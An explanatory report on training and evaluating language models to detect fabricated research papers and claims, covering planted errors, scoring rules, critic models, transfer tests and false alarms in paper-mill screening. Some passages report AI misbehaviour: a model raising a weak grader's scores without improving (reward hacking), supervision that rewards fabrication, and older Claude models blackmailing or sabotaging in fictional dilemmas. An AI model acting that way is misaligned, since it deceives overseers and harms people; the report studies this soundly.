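| Source | What the label records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in genuine papers | The exact fault and where it is | Someone chose which errors to plant |
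| Wholly invented papers | That no experiment took place | The generator's style gives them away |
| Retracted papers | That a journal withdrew the paper | Labels come late, and many never come |
| Invented fields with known rules | Everything, because a program sets the rules | Simpler than real research |

Planted errors make grading easier. McAleese and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which of two criticisms was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug to compare them with. Critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because the inconsistent ratings were a poor training signal.

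Producing good errors is harder. When Xi and colleagues extended their benchmark to 100 computer science papers outside machine learning, only 7% of the errors GPT 5 planted passed the filters, compared with 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A training set can include some of the easy errors a benchmark would discard, because a model also has to learn the simple cases.

Wholly invented papers teach the model made-up results, while planting an error in a real paper usually leaves most of its data real. Retracted papers have the advantage that real authors wrote them to deceive real editors. But if 5.8% of unretracted papers are also fake, as Sabel and colleagues estimated for biomedicine, then 58 of every 1,000 "genuine" examples have the wrong label. Unretracted fakes tend to be the careful ones, so training would penalise the model for catching the papers that investigators miss. The developer can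 reduce this problem by using older papers, which journals have had longer to retract, and by rechecking the labels before each training run. The developer must also remove retraction notices and test whether the model has already memorised the case.

Training a model on an invented field prevents it from relying on memory. Suppose a developer makes up a crystal called velmite. A program specifies that velmite's hardness rises with the square root of the baking time, that each measurement has a random error of about 3%, and that one blue dye reverses the effect. The program then simulates experiments, and a language model writes up the results as the genuine papers. For the fabricated papers, it makes up the numbers without running the program. A nonsense claim might refer to "the hardness of the baking time", while the claim about the blue dye would be surprising but true. The simulated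 noise may be tidier than real noise, so a model could do well on velmite papers and still fail on real papers about kidneys.

Whatever the source, each fabricated example needs a genuine twin that matches it in everything except the fabrication. Otherwise the model can learn a shortcut. In the dataset behind the TAB-AUDIT detector, for instance, AI wrote every invented paper and people wrote every real one. The table compares that design with a balanced one, using 200 papers in each:

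| | Unbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote it, real results | 100 | 50 |
| AI wrote it, real results | 0 | 50 |
| People wrote it, invented results | 0 | 50 |
| AI wrote it, invented results | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy of a model that only recognises AI writing | 100% | 50% |

In the balanced set, a model that relies on recognising AI writing does no better than guessing, so it has to find another way to detect fabrication. The developer can fill the two missing groups by having AI write up real experiments and by paying researchers to invent data, as the Stroop study did.

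Planted errors also need twins. A language model that rewrites a paragraph to insert a wrong group size may leave other traces in the text, so the twin should be the same paragraph, rewritten by the same model, with the right group size. McAleese and colleagues looked for such traces by training classifiers of different sizes to spot altered code. Small classifiers did badly, so the bugs had no obvious giveaway. A developer could run the same test on altered papers. If a model too weak to check the sums can still tell the twins apart, the set contains a shortcut.

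The training set should include genuine trials with huge effects and fabricated trials with modest ones. If every fabricated trial halves deaths and every genuine one reduces them by 5%, the model will learn to reject breakthroughs. The set should also include papers with honest mistakes. If a developer plants a typing error so that a paper's groups add up to 202 instead of 212, the target answer should be that the numbers don't fit. Labeling the paper "fabricated" would train the model to accuse people of fraud over typing errors.

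### Rewarding the right degree of confidence

If the developer scores each verdict only as right or wrong, the model loses as much for a hesitant mistake as for a confident one. A squared-error score avoids this. Let p be the probability of fabrication that the model gives, and let y be 1 if the paper is fabricated and 0 if it is genuine. The cost is (p − y)²:

| Probability given | Cost if the paper is genuine | Cost if it is fabricated |
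|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

On a genuine paper, a confident accusation of 0.9 costs nine times as much as a mild suspicion of 0.3. The score also favours honest probabilities. If 30% of papers with certain features are fabricated, the average cost of answering p for those papers is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

This is lowest at p = 0.3, where it is 0.21. Answering 0.9 would cost 0.57 on average, and answering 0 would cost 0.30.

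A false accusation may do far more harm than a missed fabrication, but it is better to train the model to give honest probabilities and account for this difference when choosing what to do, as in the earlier threshold for changing the dosing note. Multiplying the training penalty on genuine papers by nine would distort the probabilities. For papers with an even chance of being fabricated, the model would get the lowest average penalty by answering 0.1, and the pharmacist would read "10%" where the true figure is 50%.

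If only 5% of the training papers are fabricated, a model that always outputs 0.05 has an average squared error of just 0.0475, even though it has learned nothing about the papers. If half are fabricated, giving the same output every time produces an average squared error of at least 0.25. But a model trained on equal numbers of fabricated and genuine papers will overestimate fabrication in ordinary use, where it is rarer. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in the training set. At a base rate of 5%, the odds fall to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, assuming the features are as informative as before. The developer has to make this correction before anyone relies on the output.

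A model's untrained confidence is a poor substitute for the checks. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four small open models how confident they were in their answers. Confidence was higher for fabricated answers than for correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

### Rewarding the finding and the message separately

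A model can find a fault and fail to mention it, so the developer needs two rewards. The first depends on the model's list of findings. It goes up if the list contains the planted fault and down for each false finding. The second depends only on the message to the user:

| Example | Message that earns the second reward | Message that earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney paper with a planted wrong group size | "I haven't changed the note, because the two groups add up to 202 patients and the paper reports 212." | "Here is the new note. As always, please verify all figures." |
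| Its genuine twin | The new dosing note, with any real limits of the evidence | A refusal, or a vague warning about fraud |

The genuine twin stops the model from earning the reward by attaching the same warning to everything. With separate scores for judgement and messages, the developer can also see which to fix. In Zyskind's test, GPT-6 Astra judged well but seldom stated its judgements plainly, so it would need training on its messages and hardly any on its judgement.

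Scoring messages requires a grader, usually another language model, and the model being trained may learn to raise the grader's scores without improving its messages. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained models to write research plans, with a fairly weak model grading each plan against a list of requirements. The weak grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but on some requirements a stronger grader's scores stopped improving. For planted faults, the developer can avoid much of this problem by using ordinary code to compare each finding's location with the fault's. For messages, the developer can use a stronger grader that plays no part in training to detect when higher scores no longer reflect better messages.

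### OpenAI's critic models and their successors

OpenAI's work in 2024 is an early example of training on planted faults. McAleese and colleagues wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, since those people often missed bugs in its code. They trained a model called CriticGPT in these steps:

1. Paid programmers insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review.
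2. They check that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They rate several criticisms of the altered code, including on whether each one caught the bug.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their overall ratings.
5. CriticGPT learns to write criticisms that the reward model rates highly.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than programmers from the same group, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match it. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

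But the critics also reported more trivial or imaginary bugs than people did. Critics that raised more points caught more real bugs and invented more false ones. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 criticisms of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

rating + L × number of passages criticised

The reward model produces the rating, and the developer sets L. Suppose one criticism has a rating of 2.0 and raises two points, while another has a rating of 1.7 and raises five. The first scores higher when L is 0, but the second scores higher, by 2.7 to 2.4, when L is 0.2. A tool for the pharmacist would need a low L, because each false finding could delay a useful drug. Programmers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so having a person review the findings can also reduce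 false alarms.

The skill partly carried over to other tasks. OpenAI ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic objected and a second rater read the objection, that rater marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second raters without the critic. Reading the criticism helped raters, but the difference also arises because the 24% covers only answers to which the critic objected, and some raters may have wrongly accepted a confident objection. On difficult competition problems, the critics did not significantly help people choose the correct program.

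Later developers applied the idea to research papers. According to *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, DeepReviewer learned from about 13,000 ICLR papers, and ReviewRL added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards. InternReviewer learned from papers from three machine learning conferences, along with their reviews and the authors' replies. *PaperCritic* (2026) uses one model to reward soundness and another to reward substance, so a review has to do well on both.

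Conference reviews are plentiful, but they are a poor guide to errors. Reviewers for *The BMJ* missed about two-thirds of the major errors that Schroter and colleagues had planted. A model that imitates such reviews could learn to overlook the same errors. For detecting fabrication, OpenAI's older method of planting the fault first still seems the better starting point. McAleese and colleagues also suggested that models, rather than people, insert the faults, and Xi and colleagues have since done this for papers.

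### Can a grader who sees only text teach honesty?

When nobody planted the fault, the grader may not know whether an answer is true. Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot train it to be honest. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't.

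The argument begins with a model that sees only the question. Honesty here means responding correctly with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for mistakes. The model should report the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline if it doesn't, but it can't tell which is true, so it responds the same way in both cases. It would therefore have to report a conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and also decline with probability at least 1 − ε. These add up to at least 2 × (1 − ε), which is impossible when ε is below 0.5 because the total would exceed 1. With an allowance of 10%, for example, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time.

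The proof is correct for a model that sees only the question, but a model with a search tool gets different results depending on whether the study exists. Mason and Anand maintain that the proof still applies if the model searches and then outputs only text. That doesn't follow, because the response then depends on the search results too. In their next step, they accept that a model with retrieved documents could in principle respond differently in the two cases.

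Their second proof concerns whether such a model could learn to do so:

1. The supervisor can spend only a limited amount on checking each answer.
2. Checking a plausible claim about an obscure study costs more than that.
3. The supervisor therefore sees the same text whether the claim is true or invented, and gives the same reward.
4. The same reward can't teach the model to behave differently in the two cases.

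In practice, Mason and Anand add, supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to none, so the model learns to fabricate.

The argument depends on the second step. A developer who planted a wrong group size already knows the answer, and recalculating a percentage takes almost no effort. Mason and Anand limit the argument to supervision after release, when a model is answering live questions, and exclude training data that people prepare in advance with full information. The argument therefore doesn't rule out training on planted faults, although their abstract applies it to any training procedure. The proof also considers only rewards for claims that nobody has the resources to check. A model might learn to decline to answer by training on questions that a supervisor can check, then do the same with the others, but experiments would need to test this.

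The argument does apply to a grader who reads an answer about the kidney trial and rewards it for sounding careful. Adding a second grader who sees only the first one's report doesn't help, because the report can't contain more information about the trial than the first grader had. To help, the second grader has to open the paper or the registry.

Mason and Anand's own solution uses entropy, a signal from inside the model that is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. They tested it on 200 questions, half of which had no answer. Without any checking, 75.8% of responses were right. Checking the 30% of responses with the highest entropy raised this to 90.2%. Selecting the same share by response length, which requires no extra computation, raised it to 87.6%. Entropy was lower for invented citations than for real ones, so they added a citation lookup, which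 brought the result to 91.8%. The test covered only fabrications that the models produced themselves, so entropy may not help with those written by someone else.

### Testing on fields and fabrications absent from training

A high score on familiar examples doesn't show that a model has learned to check. To test transfer, the developer keeps whole categories out of training:

| Held out | Example | What a large drop would suggest |
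|---|---|---|
| A field | Train on medicine and psychology, test on materials science | The model relied on the field's vocabulary or typical results |
| A generator | Train on papers invented by one family of models, test on another family and on people | It relied on the generator's style |
| A kind of fabrication | Train on impossible sums and invented references, test on copied noise | It learned a list of faults, not a habit of checking |

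A final test should hold out all three at once, because the pharmacist's paper could be new in all three ways. The test should also include genuine twins, and the developer should set the threshold before running it. At its existing threshold, TAB-AUDIT caught only about a fifth of the papers from a newer generator.

*PeerReveal* (2026) shows what such a test can reveal, although its detector looks for AI-written peer reviews and not for fabrication. The detector sorts reviews into three classes, including AI-generated and AI-rewritten. Its score, macro-F1, combines how many reviews of each class it finds with how many of its labels are right:

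| Field tested | Trained on all three fields | Trained without this field |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 77.8 | 68.8 |
| Nature journals | 80.9 | 74.9 |
| PeerJ journals | 84.8 | 76.7 |

Leaving a field out of training lowered the detector's score by 6 to 9 points. Leaving out a family of language models had almost no effect, and the detector still recognised at least 98.7% of that family's reviews as AI-written. A fabrication detector could show the opposite pattern, because arithmetic is the same in every field while newer generators may invent more realistic numbers. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that does well on one kind of held-out test will do well on another.

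*PaperCritic* rightly tests its two models outside the field they were trained in. They learn from ICLR submissions, then review papers from Nature journals in the physical, biological and health sciences. But they are scored on the quality of their reviews, so even a perfect score would not show that they can recognise invented data. A direct experiment could keep this split between fields and test models on fabricated papers, each matched with a genuine counterpart.

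Other research skills do seem to carry over between fields. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a model trained to write research plans in medicine also improved its plans in machine learning, by 15% relative to the original model. But a plan can improve by becoming more complete, which helps in every field, and making a plan complete is a different skill from noticing that a blood test can't measure tiredness.

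A model trained on some kinds of fault seems less certain to catch other kinds. McAleese and colleagues found that their critic learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If a training set contains hundreds of impossible mean values and only a few mislabelled numbers, a model may stop reporting mislabelled numbers.

### Whether the habit carries over

The model must also use the checks when nobody asks for them. Anthropic's Claude models have improved fastest at this. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. Late that year, Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time, and later more than 90%. GPT and Gemini models still pushed back less often.

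Such a rapid rise suggests that developers can train pushback across several fields at once. The earlier of these Claude models probably weren't trained on the benchmark's questions, since Arena described the results only in early 2026. But the trend can't show which part of the training caused the rise. It also doesn't show how much of the rise comes from better judgement, because BullshitBench doesn't pair its nonsense questions with similar sensible ones.

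Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a better idea of what makes trained behaviour carry over. They studied a different problem. In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work to reach a goal. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved:

| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the test |
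|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas much like the test | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% or less |

The advice examples look least like the test, but they worked at least as well as the others and needed far less text. Their quality mattered a great deal. When Claude did not revise the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

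This suggests that training examples about fabrication should explain why a check works. A model that has only seen "5.19 is impossible" may repeat the accusation when each of the 28 scores averages three questions. It is more likely to notice that 84 whole numbers can produce that mean if it has learned why 28 can't. The examples should also vary in setting. Kutasov and colleagues found that training carried over better even when they only added descriptions of tools the model never needed. Their results come from one company and concern ethics, so applying them to fabrication is an extrapolation.

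OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success in early results from midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its final training as an assistant. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those described. This effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not extend to more realistic tests. Documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference on those tests either. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents survived later training. The two groups used different models and documents, so both results may be right.

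In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is also cautious, stating that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This later and broader judgement from the same company is a reason not to expect too much from the success with dilemmas.

The checks themselves will probably transfer better than the habit of using them. Code that tests a percentage works equally well on a kidney trial and a survey of shoppers, once the model has read the figures correctly. But the model also has to decide to run the code, for example when asked for a dosing note, and it may not do so in situations far from those in training. A transfer test should therefore include ordinary requests that don't mention checking, such as rewriting a note, summarising a report or filling in a spreadsheet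 from a paper.

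## False alarms on true claims and fabrications that pass the checks

A model trained to check claims can still reject true ones or accept invented ones. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was investigating, and in five months it recorded 39 major errors. Most involved a model accepting a fake, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight. But Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, and Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

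OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. A bigger limitation for measuring false alarms is that Full Fact asked about claims already under suspicion, so its results can't show how often these models reject ordinary true news.

### Disbelief of true recent claims

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's new model, Gemini 3, that the year was 2025. Its training data stopped in 2024 and it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accused him of trickery and accepted the date only once it could look things up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from the same month, describes similar disbelief during ordinary work. The writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter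 about recent AI news. Although its instructions gave the correct date, in its reasoning the model treated the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as nonexistent.

The training data probably explains this. If the data stops in 2024, everything in it about November 2025 is a forecast, a plan or a story. A model can learn from this that texts with such dates are not factual, even though most of the ones people give it in November 2025 are factual.

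The model may also treat a gap in its training data as evidence against a claim. If it doesn't recognize a disease that doctors supposedly described in 1950, it has some reason for doubt, because its training data would probably have mentioned a real one. But it would have no record of an event after its training cutoff whether or not the event happened, so the missing record isn't evidence either way.

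In January 2026, chatbots gave users false alarms about a real event, the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the capture, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that answers like these could persuade users that somebody has manipulated them.

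CJR's researchers blame ChatGPT's first answer on the software that decides when to search, not on the training cutoff. Two days after the raid, they asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model in that time. It may have adjusted something in between, but ChatGPT had a search tool on the first day too. *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude also started by replying that the event had not happened as far as it knew, but then searched and summarised ten news sources.

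Searching doesn't always end a model's doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, by jefftk, quotes reasoning in which Gemini treats a request for news in 2026 as a request for a "future forecast". Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after spending a lot of time on imaginary scenarios.

### When the look-up goes wrong

A model with a search tool can still raise false alarms if it misjudges what it finds. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them genuine. Their average accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%. It rejected all 50 invalid references but also 88% of the genuine ones, so its likelihood ratio was only 100/88, or about 1.1.

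Ordinary software can make the same mistake. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language model research could not be found. After a reader's question prompted him to check his program, he retracted the finding in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). None of the 939 references the program had flagged was fabricated. It had often copied extra text into the identifiers when reading references from PDF files, so the look-ups failed. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the surveys.

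İlter then repeated the audit using the surveys' source files. Among the 9,012 references he could check, he found 13 fabrications, or 0.14%. The first program had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed most of the real cases, because nine of the 13 were in papers it had failed to read.

The new audit records a failed look-up as "not checked", never as evidence that a work doesn't exist. A model should make the same distinction. If the trial registry's website is down, the model should tell the pharmacist that it couldn't check the kidney trial's registration, not that the trial is unregistered.

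### Surprise as a reason to look something up

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. A year earlier, most readers would have taken such an announcement for a hoax. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

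All 722 manuscripts were surprising, so only checking the mathematics could have singled out those three. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A formal proof is written as code for a program such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from the previous ones, so a wrong sign would normally make a step fail. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to the "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

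Other kinds of claim need other evidence:

| Surprising claim | What can settle it | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| A news event | Current reports from several independent sources | Details that early reports got wrong |
| A mathematical proof | A version that a computer has checked | Whether the coded theorem is the one the paper announces |
| A computer experiment | The code and saved results, run again | Whether the test measures what the authors claim |
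| A clinical trial | Patient records, then a second trial by another team | Whether the drug works in other kinds of patient |

Until such evidence is available, the model should report that the claim is unconfirmed. The pharmacist can then leave the dosing note unchanged for now without dismissing the kidney trial as fake.

Teaching a model the warning signs of falsehood can make it reject true claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, sorted the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear or to authority. They asked models to rate how believable 40 true claims and 240 false ones were, on a scale from 1 to 7. These claims all concerned events after October 2023, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4o-mini.

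In the researchers' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash without a briefing rated true claims an average of 0.88 points higher than false ones. A briefing on persuasion strategies halved this gap to 0.44, because the model believed true claims less but did not believe false ones any less. Adding a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false widened the gap to 1.96. True reports can also quote authorities and frighten people, and the reminder apparently stopped the model from rating them lower for it.

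GPT-4o had written every false claim, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the models' results may partly reflect differences in writing style. The same briefing and reminder had a weaker effect on people. Among 749 American adults, the briefing and reminder did not significantly widen the gap in belief between true and false claims overall, but they widened it by 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims. Belief in true claims stayed the same.

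### The screening of cancer papers

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) shows how false alarms accumulate. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on titles and abstracts, using as fake examples 2,202 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills. The model flagged about a tenth of all cancer papers. Its training labels rest on publishers' retraction notices, which vary in how much evidence they give.

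The researchers could not verify that thousands of papers were genuine, so they chose 2,202 that seemed safe to treat as genuine. A third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four leading journals. Highly cited papers from Taiwan made up 28%, and Chinese papers from the same four journals made up 5%.

They tested the model on papers held back from training and on a separate list compiled by experts in image manipulation:

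| | Held-back papers | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper mill papers flagged | 239 of 276 (87%) | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) |
| Presumed genuine papers flagged | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

The model then flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers, or 9.87%. How many of these flags are wrong depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If s is the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the share of papers that come from paper mills is

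p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

With the rates from the held-back papers, p, the share of papers that come from paper mills, is (9.87% − 4.36%) / (86.6% − 4.36%), or 6.7%. Flagging 4.36% of the other 93.3%, which are genuine, produces about 108,000 false alarms, or 41% of all flags. With the rates from the experts' list, about 21,000 flags, or 8%, are false. Scancar and colleagues estimate that 30% of flags are false if 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills.

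Both false alarm rates come from papers by unusually successful or well-placed authors, so the model may flag genuine papers from ordinary laboratories more often. If it flags 8% of all genuine papers, about 207,000 of its flags, or nearly four in five, are false.

### What a flag means for honest authors

The model flagged 36% of papers whose first author worked in China and 2% of those from the United States. Part of this difference is probably real, since earlier research has linked many paper mill products to Chinese institutions. But almost all the Chinese papers in the training set were fakes, so the model may have learned to recognise how Chinese scientists write about cancer.

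Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the model's errors, which they find somewhat reassuring, are weak evidence against it. The model flagged few genuine papers, but the tests contained hardly any ordinary Chinese papers that it could have wrongly flagged. The researchers also note that 90% of the paper mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors, which doesn't look like a bias against them. A model that missed fakes from every country equally often would produce the same figure, because about 90% of the paper mill papers must have been Chinese. Chinese papers made up 47% of the two tests, and probably few of them were in the half presumed genuine. The right test would be to verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers, as the researchers suggest.

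Detectors of AI writing also raise more false alarms on non-native English writers, and an overall rate can hide this difference. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of 9,000 honest papers by native English speakers and 10% of 1,000 honest papers by non-native speakers. That is 90 false alarms in the first group and 100 in the second. The overall rate is only 1.9%, but more than half of the false alarms fall on the tenth of papers written by non-native speakers.

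Three journals now use the cancer model to screen submissions. Editors make the final decision and never reject a paper only because the model flagged it. But the journals don't tell authors about a flag, so that paper mills can't learn from it. An honest author may wait through extra checks without knowing why or having a chance to explain. The editor can't identify the suspicious wording either, because BERT produces a probability without reasons. If the editor mentions the suspicion to the author's university, it could damage a career long before anyone establishes the facts.

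### Why a published check loses force

Once a check is public, authors can run it on a paper before they submit it, either to correct honest mistakes or to avoid getting caught fabricating.

Suppose some paper mills switch to papers that the cancer model never flags, while honest authors carry on as before. Starting from the rates on the held-back papers, the evidence from a flag weakens like this:

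| Paper mill papers that adapt | Paper mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 4.4% | 20 |
| Half | 43% | 4.4% | 10 |
| 90% | 9% | 4.4% | 2 |
| 95% | 4% | 4.4% | 1 |

In the last row, a flag is no evidence of fabrication, yet the model flags as many honest authors as it did at the start. Anyone who still assumed that a flag had its original likelihood ratio of 20 would be accusing people at random.

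Scancar and colleagues expect paper mills to adapt, and this may already have begun. The number of flagged papers grew exponentially until 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. This fall doesn't show that fabrication is declining. Publishers may have fought back successfully, but paper mills may instead have used AI to replace their old templates, or the PubMed database may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

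Fabricators adapt more slowly to a secret check, but outsiders can't test whether it is fair. A better defence is to use several unrelated checks and rely mainly on evidence that a fabricator can't easily produce.

Some fabrications pass checks that nobody designed them to pass. Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found combine parts of real publications, for example by attaching invented authors and another conference's name to one paper's subject. Two of them carry the correct identifier of the paper they distort, so looking it up appears to confirm the reference. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine. İlter found the others by reading each entry as a whole.

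### Signals that are costly to imitate

A signal stays useful if an honest author can provide it easily and a fabricator can't. Fluent English no longer qualifies. These signals differ in what a fabricator would need:

| Signal | Cost to an honest author | What a fabricator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text, a standard structure, an ethics statement | Low | Almost nothing |
| Tables without arithmetic errors | Low | Some care and software |
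| Raw data and analysis code | Moderate, because of privacy and preparation | A dataset that is realistic in many ways at once |
| Records held by a hospital, laboratory or registry | Low if they already exist | Help from someone else, or a break-in |
| Replication by an independent team | High | A result that happens to be true |

Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, call data transparency "a frontline defense against misconduct". Carlisle used patient records to find false data in trials whose tables looked normal. But as realistic spreadsheets become easier to generate, a spreadsheet alone will be weaker evidence that the data are real.

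Records that other people hold should stay useful for longer. A registry stamps each entry with a date that the author can't change, a hospital pharmacy has a record of how many doses it dispensed, and an instrument's log shows when it ran. For the kidney trial, one email to the pharmacy that supplied the drug could be more useful than another ten tests of the paper's tables. Missing records, like a refusal to share data, should count only slightly against the authors.

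Replication is the hardest signal to fake, but it often takes years, and few rare-disease trials are ever replicated. A failed replication also doesn't prove fabrication, because the original result may have been a chance finding.

### What to monitor in use

A developer can't rely on the tests from before release, because the news, the generators and the fabricators all keep changing.

The developer can measure false alarms on new true claims by collecting recent events and papers every month, confirming each through outside records, and counting how many the model calls false. The set should include some that sound unlikely. The developer should report results separately for claims from after the model's cutoff and for papers by non-native writers. A small set provides limited reassurance, because a model that rejects none of 100 true claims could still have a false alarm rate as high as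 about 3%.

The developer should also have the model rate false claims of the same kind and date. Guo and colleagues used the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims, but that gap stays the same if the model lowers every rating by one point, including those for true claims. The developer should therefore track both averages as well as the gap.

To measure how often the checker misses fabrications by newly released models, the developer can have each model write up both invented and real results, then run the checker on the write-ups at its existing threshold.

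Such tests can't show how many human-made fabrications the checker misses. To estimate that number, someone has to investigate a random sample of the documents it passed. If the checker passed 9,000 documents and investigators find 4 fabrications in a sample of 200, it has probably missed about 180, though with only 4 cases the true number could easily be half or twice that.

If a journal tells authors that their papers were flagged and why, successful appeals give a minimum for the number of false alarms. Suppose 200 authors are told, 40 appeal, and the journal clears 30 of them. At least 15% of the flags were then wrong, but the true share could be much higher, because some of the 160 who didn't appeal may also have been honest but lacked the time, the English or the confidence to object. The journal can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the 160. If it investigates 40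 and clears 8, about 32 of the 160 flags were probably wrong too, which brings the estimate to 62 of the 200, or 31%.
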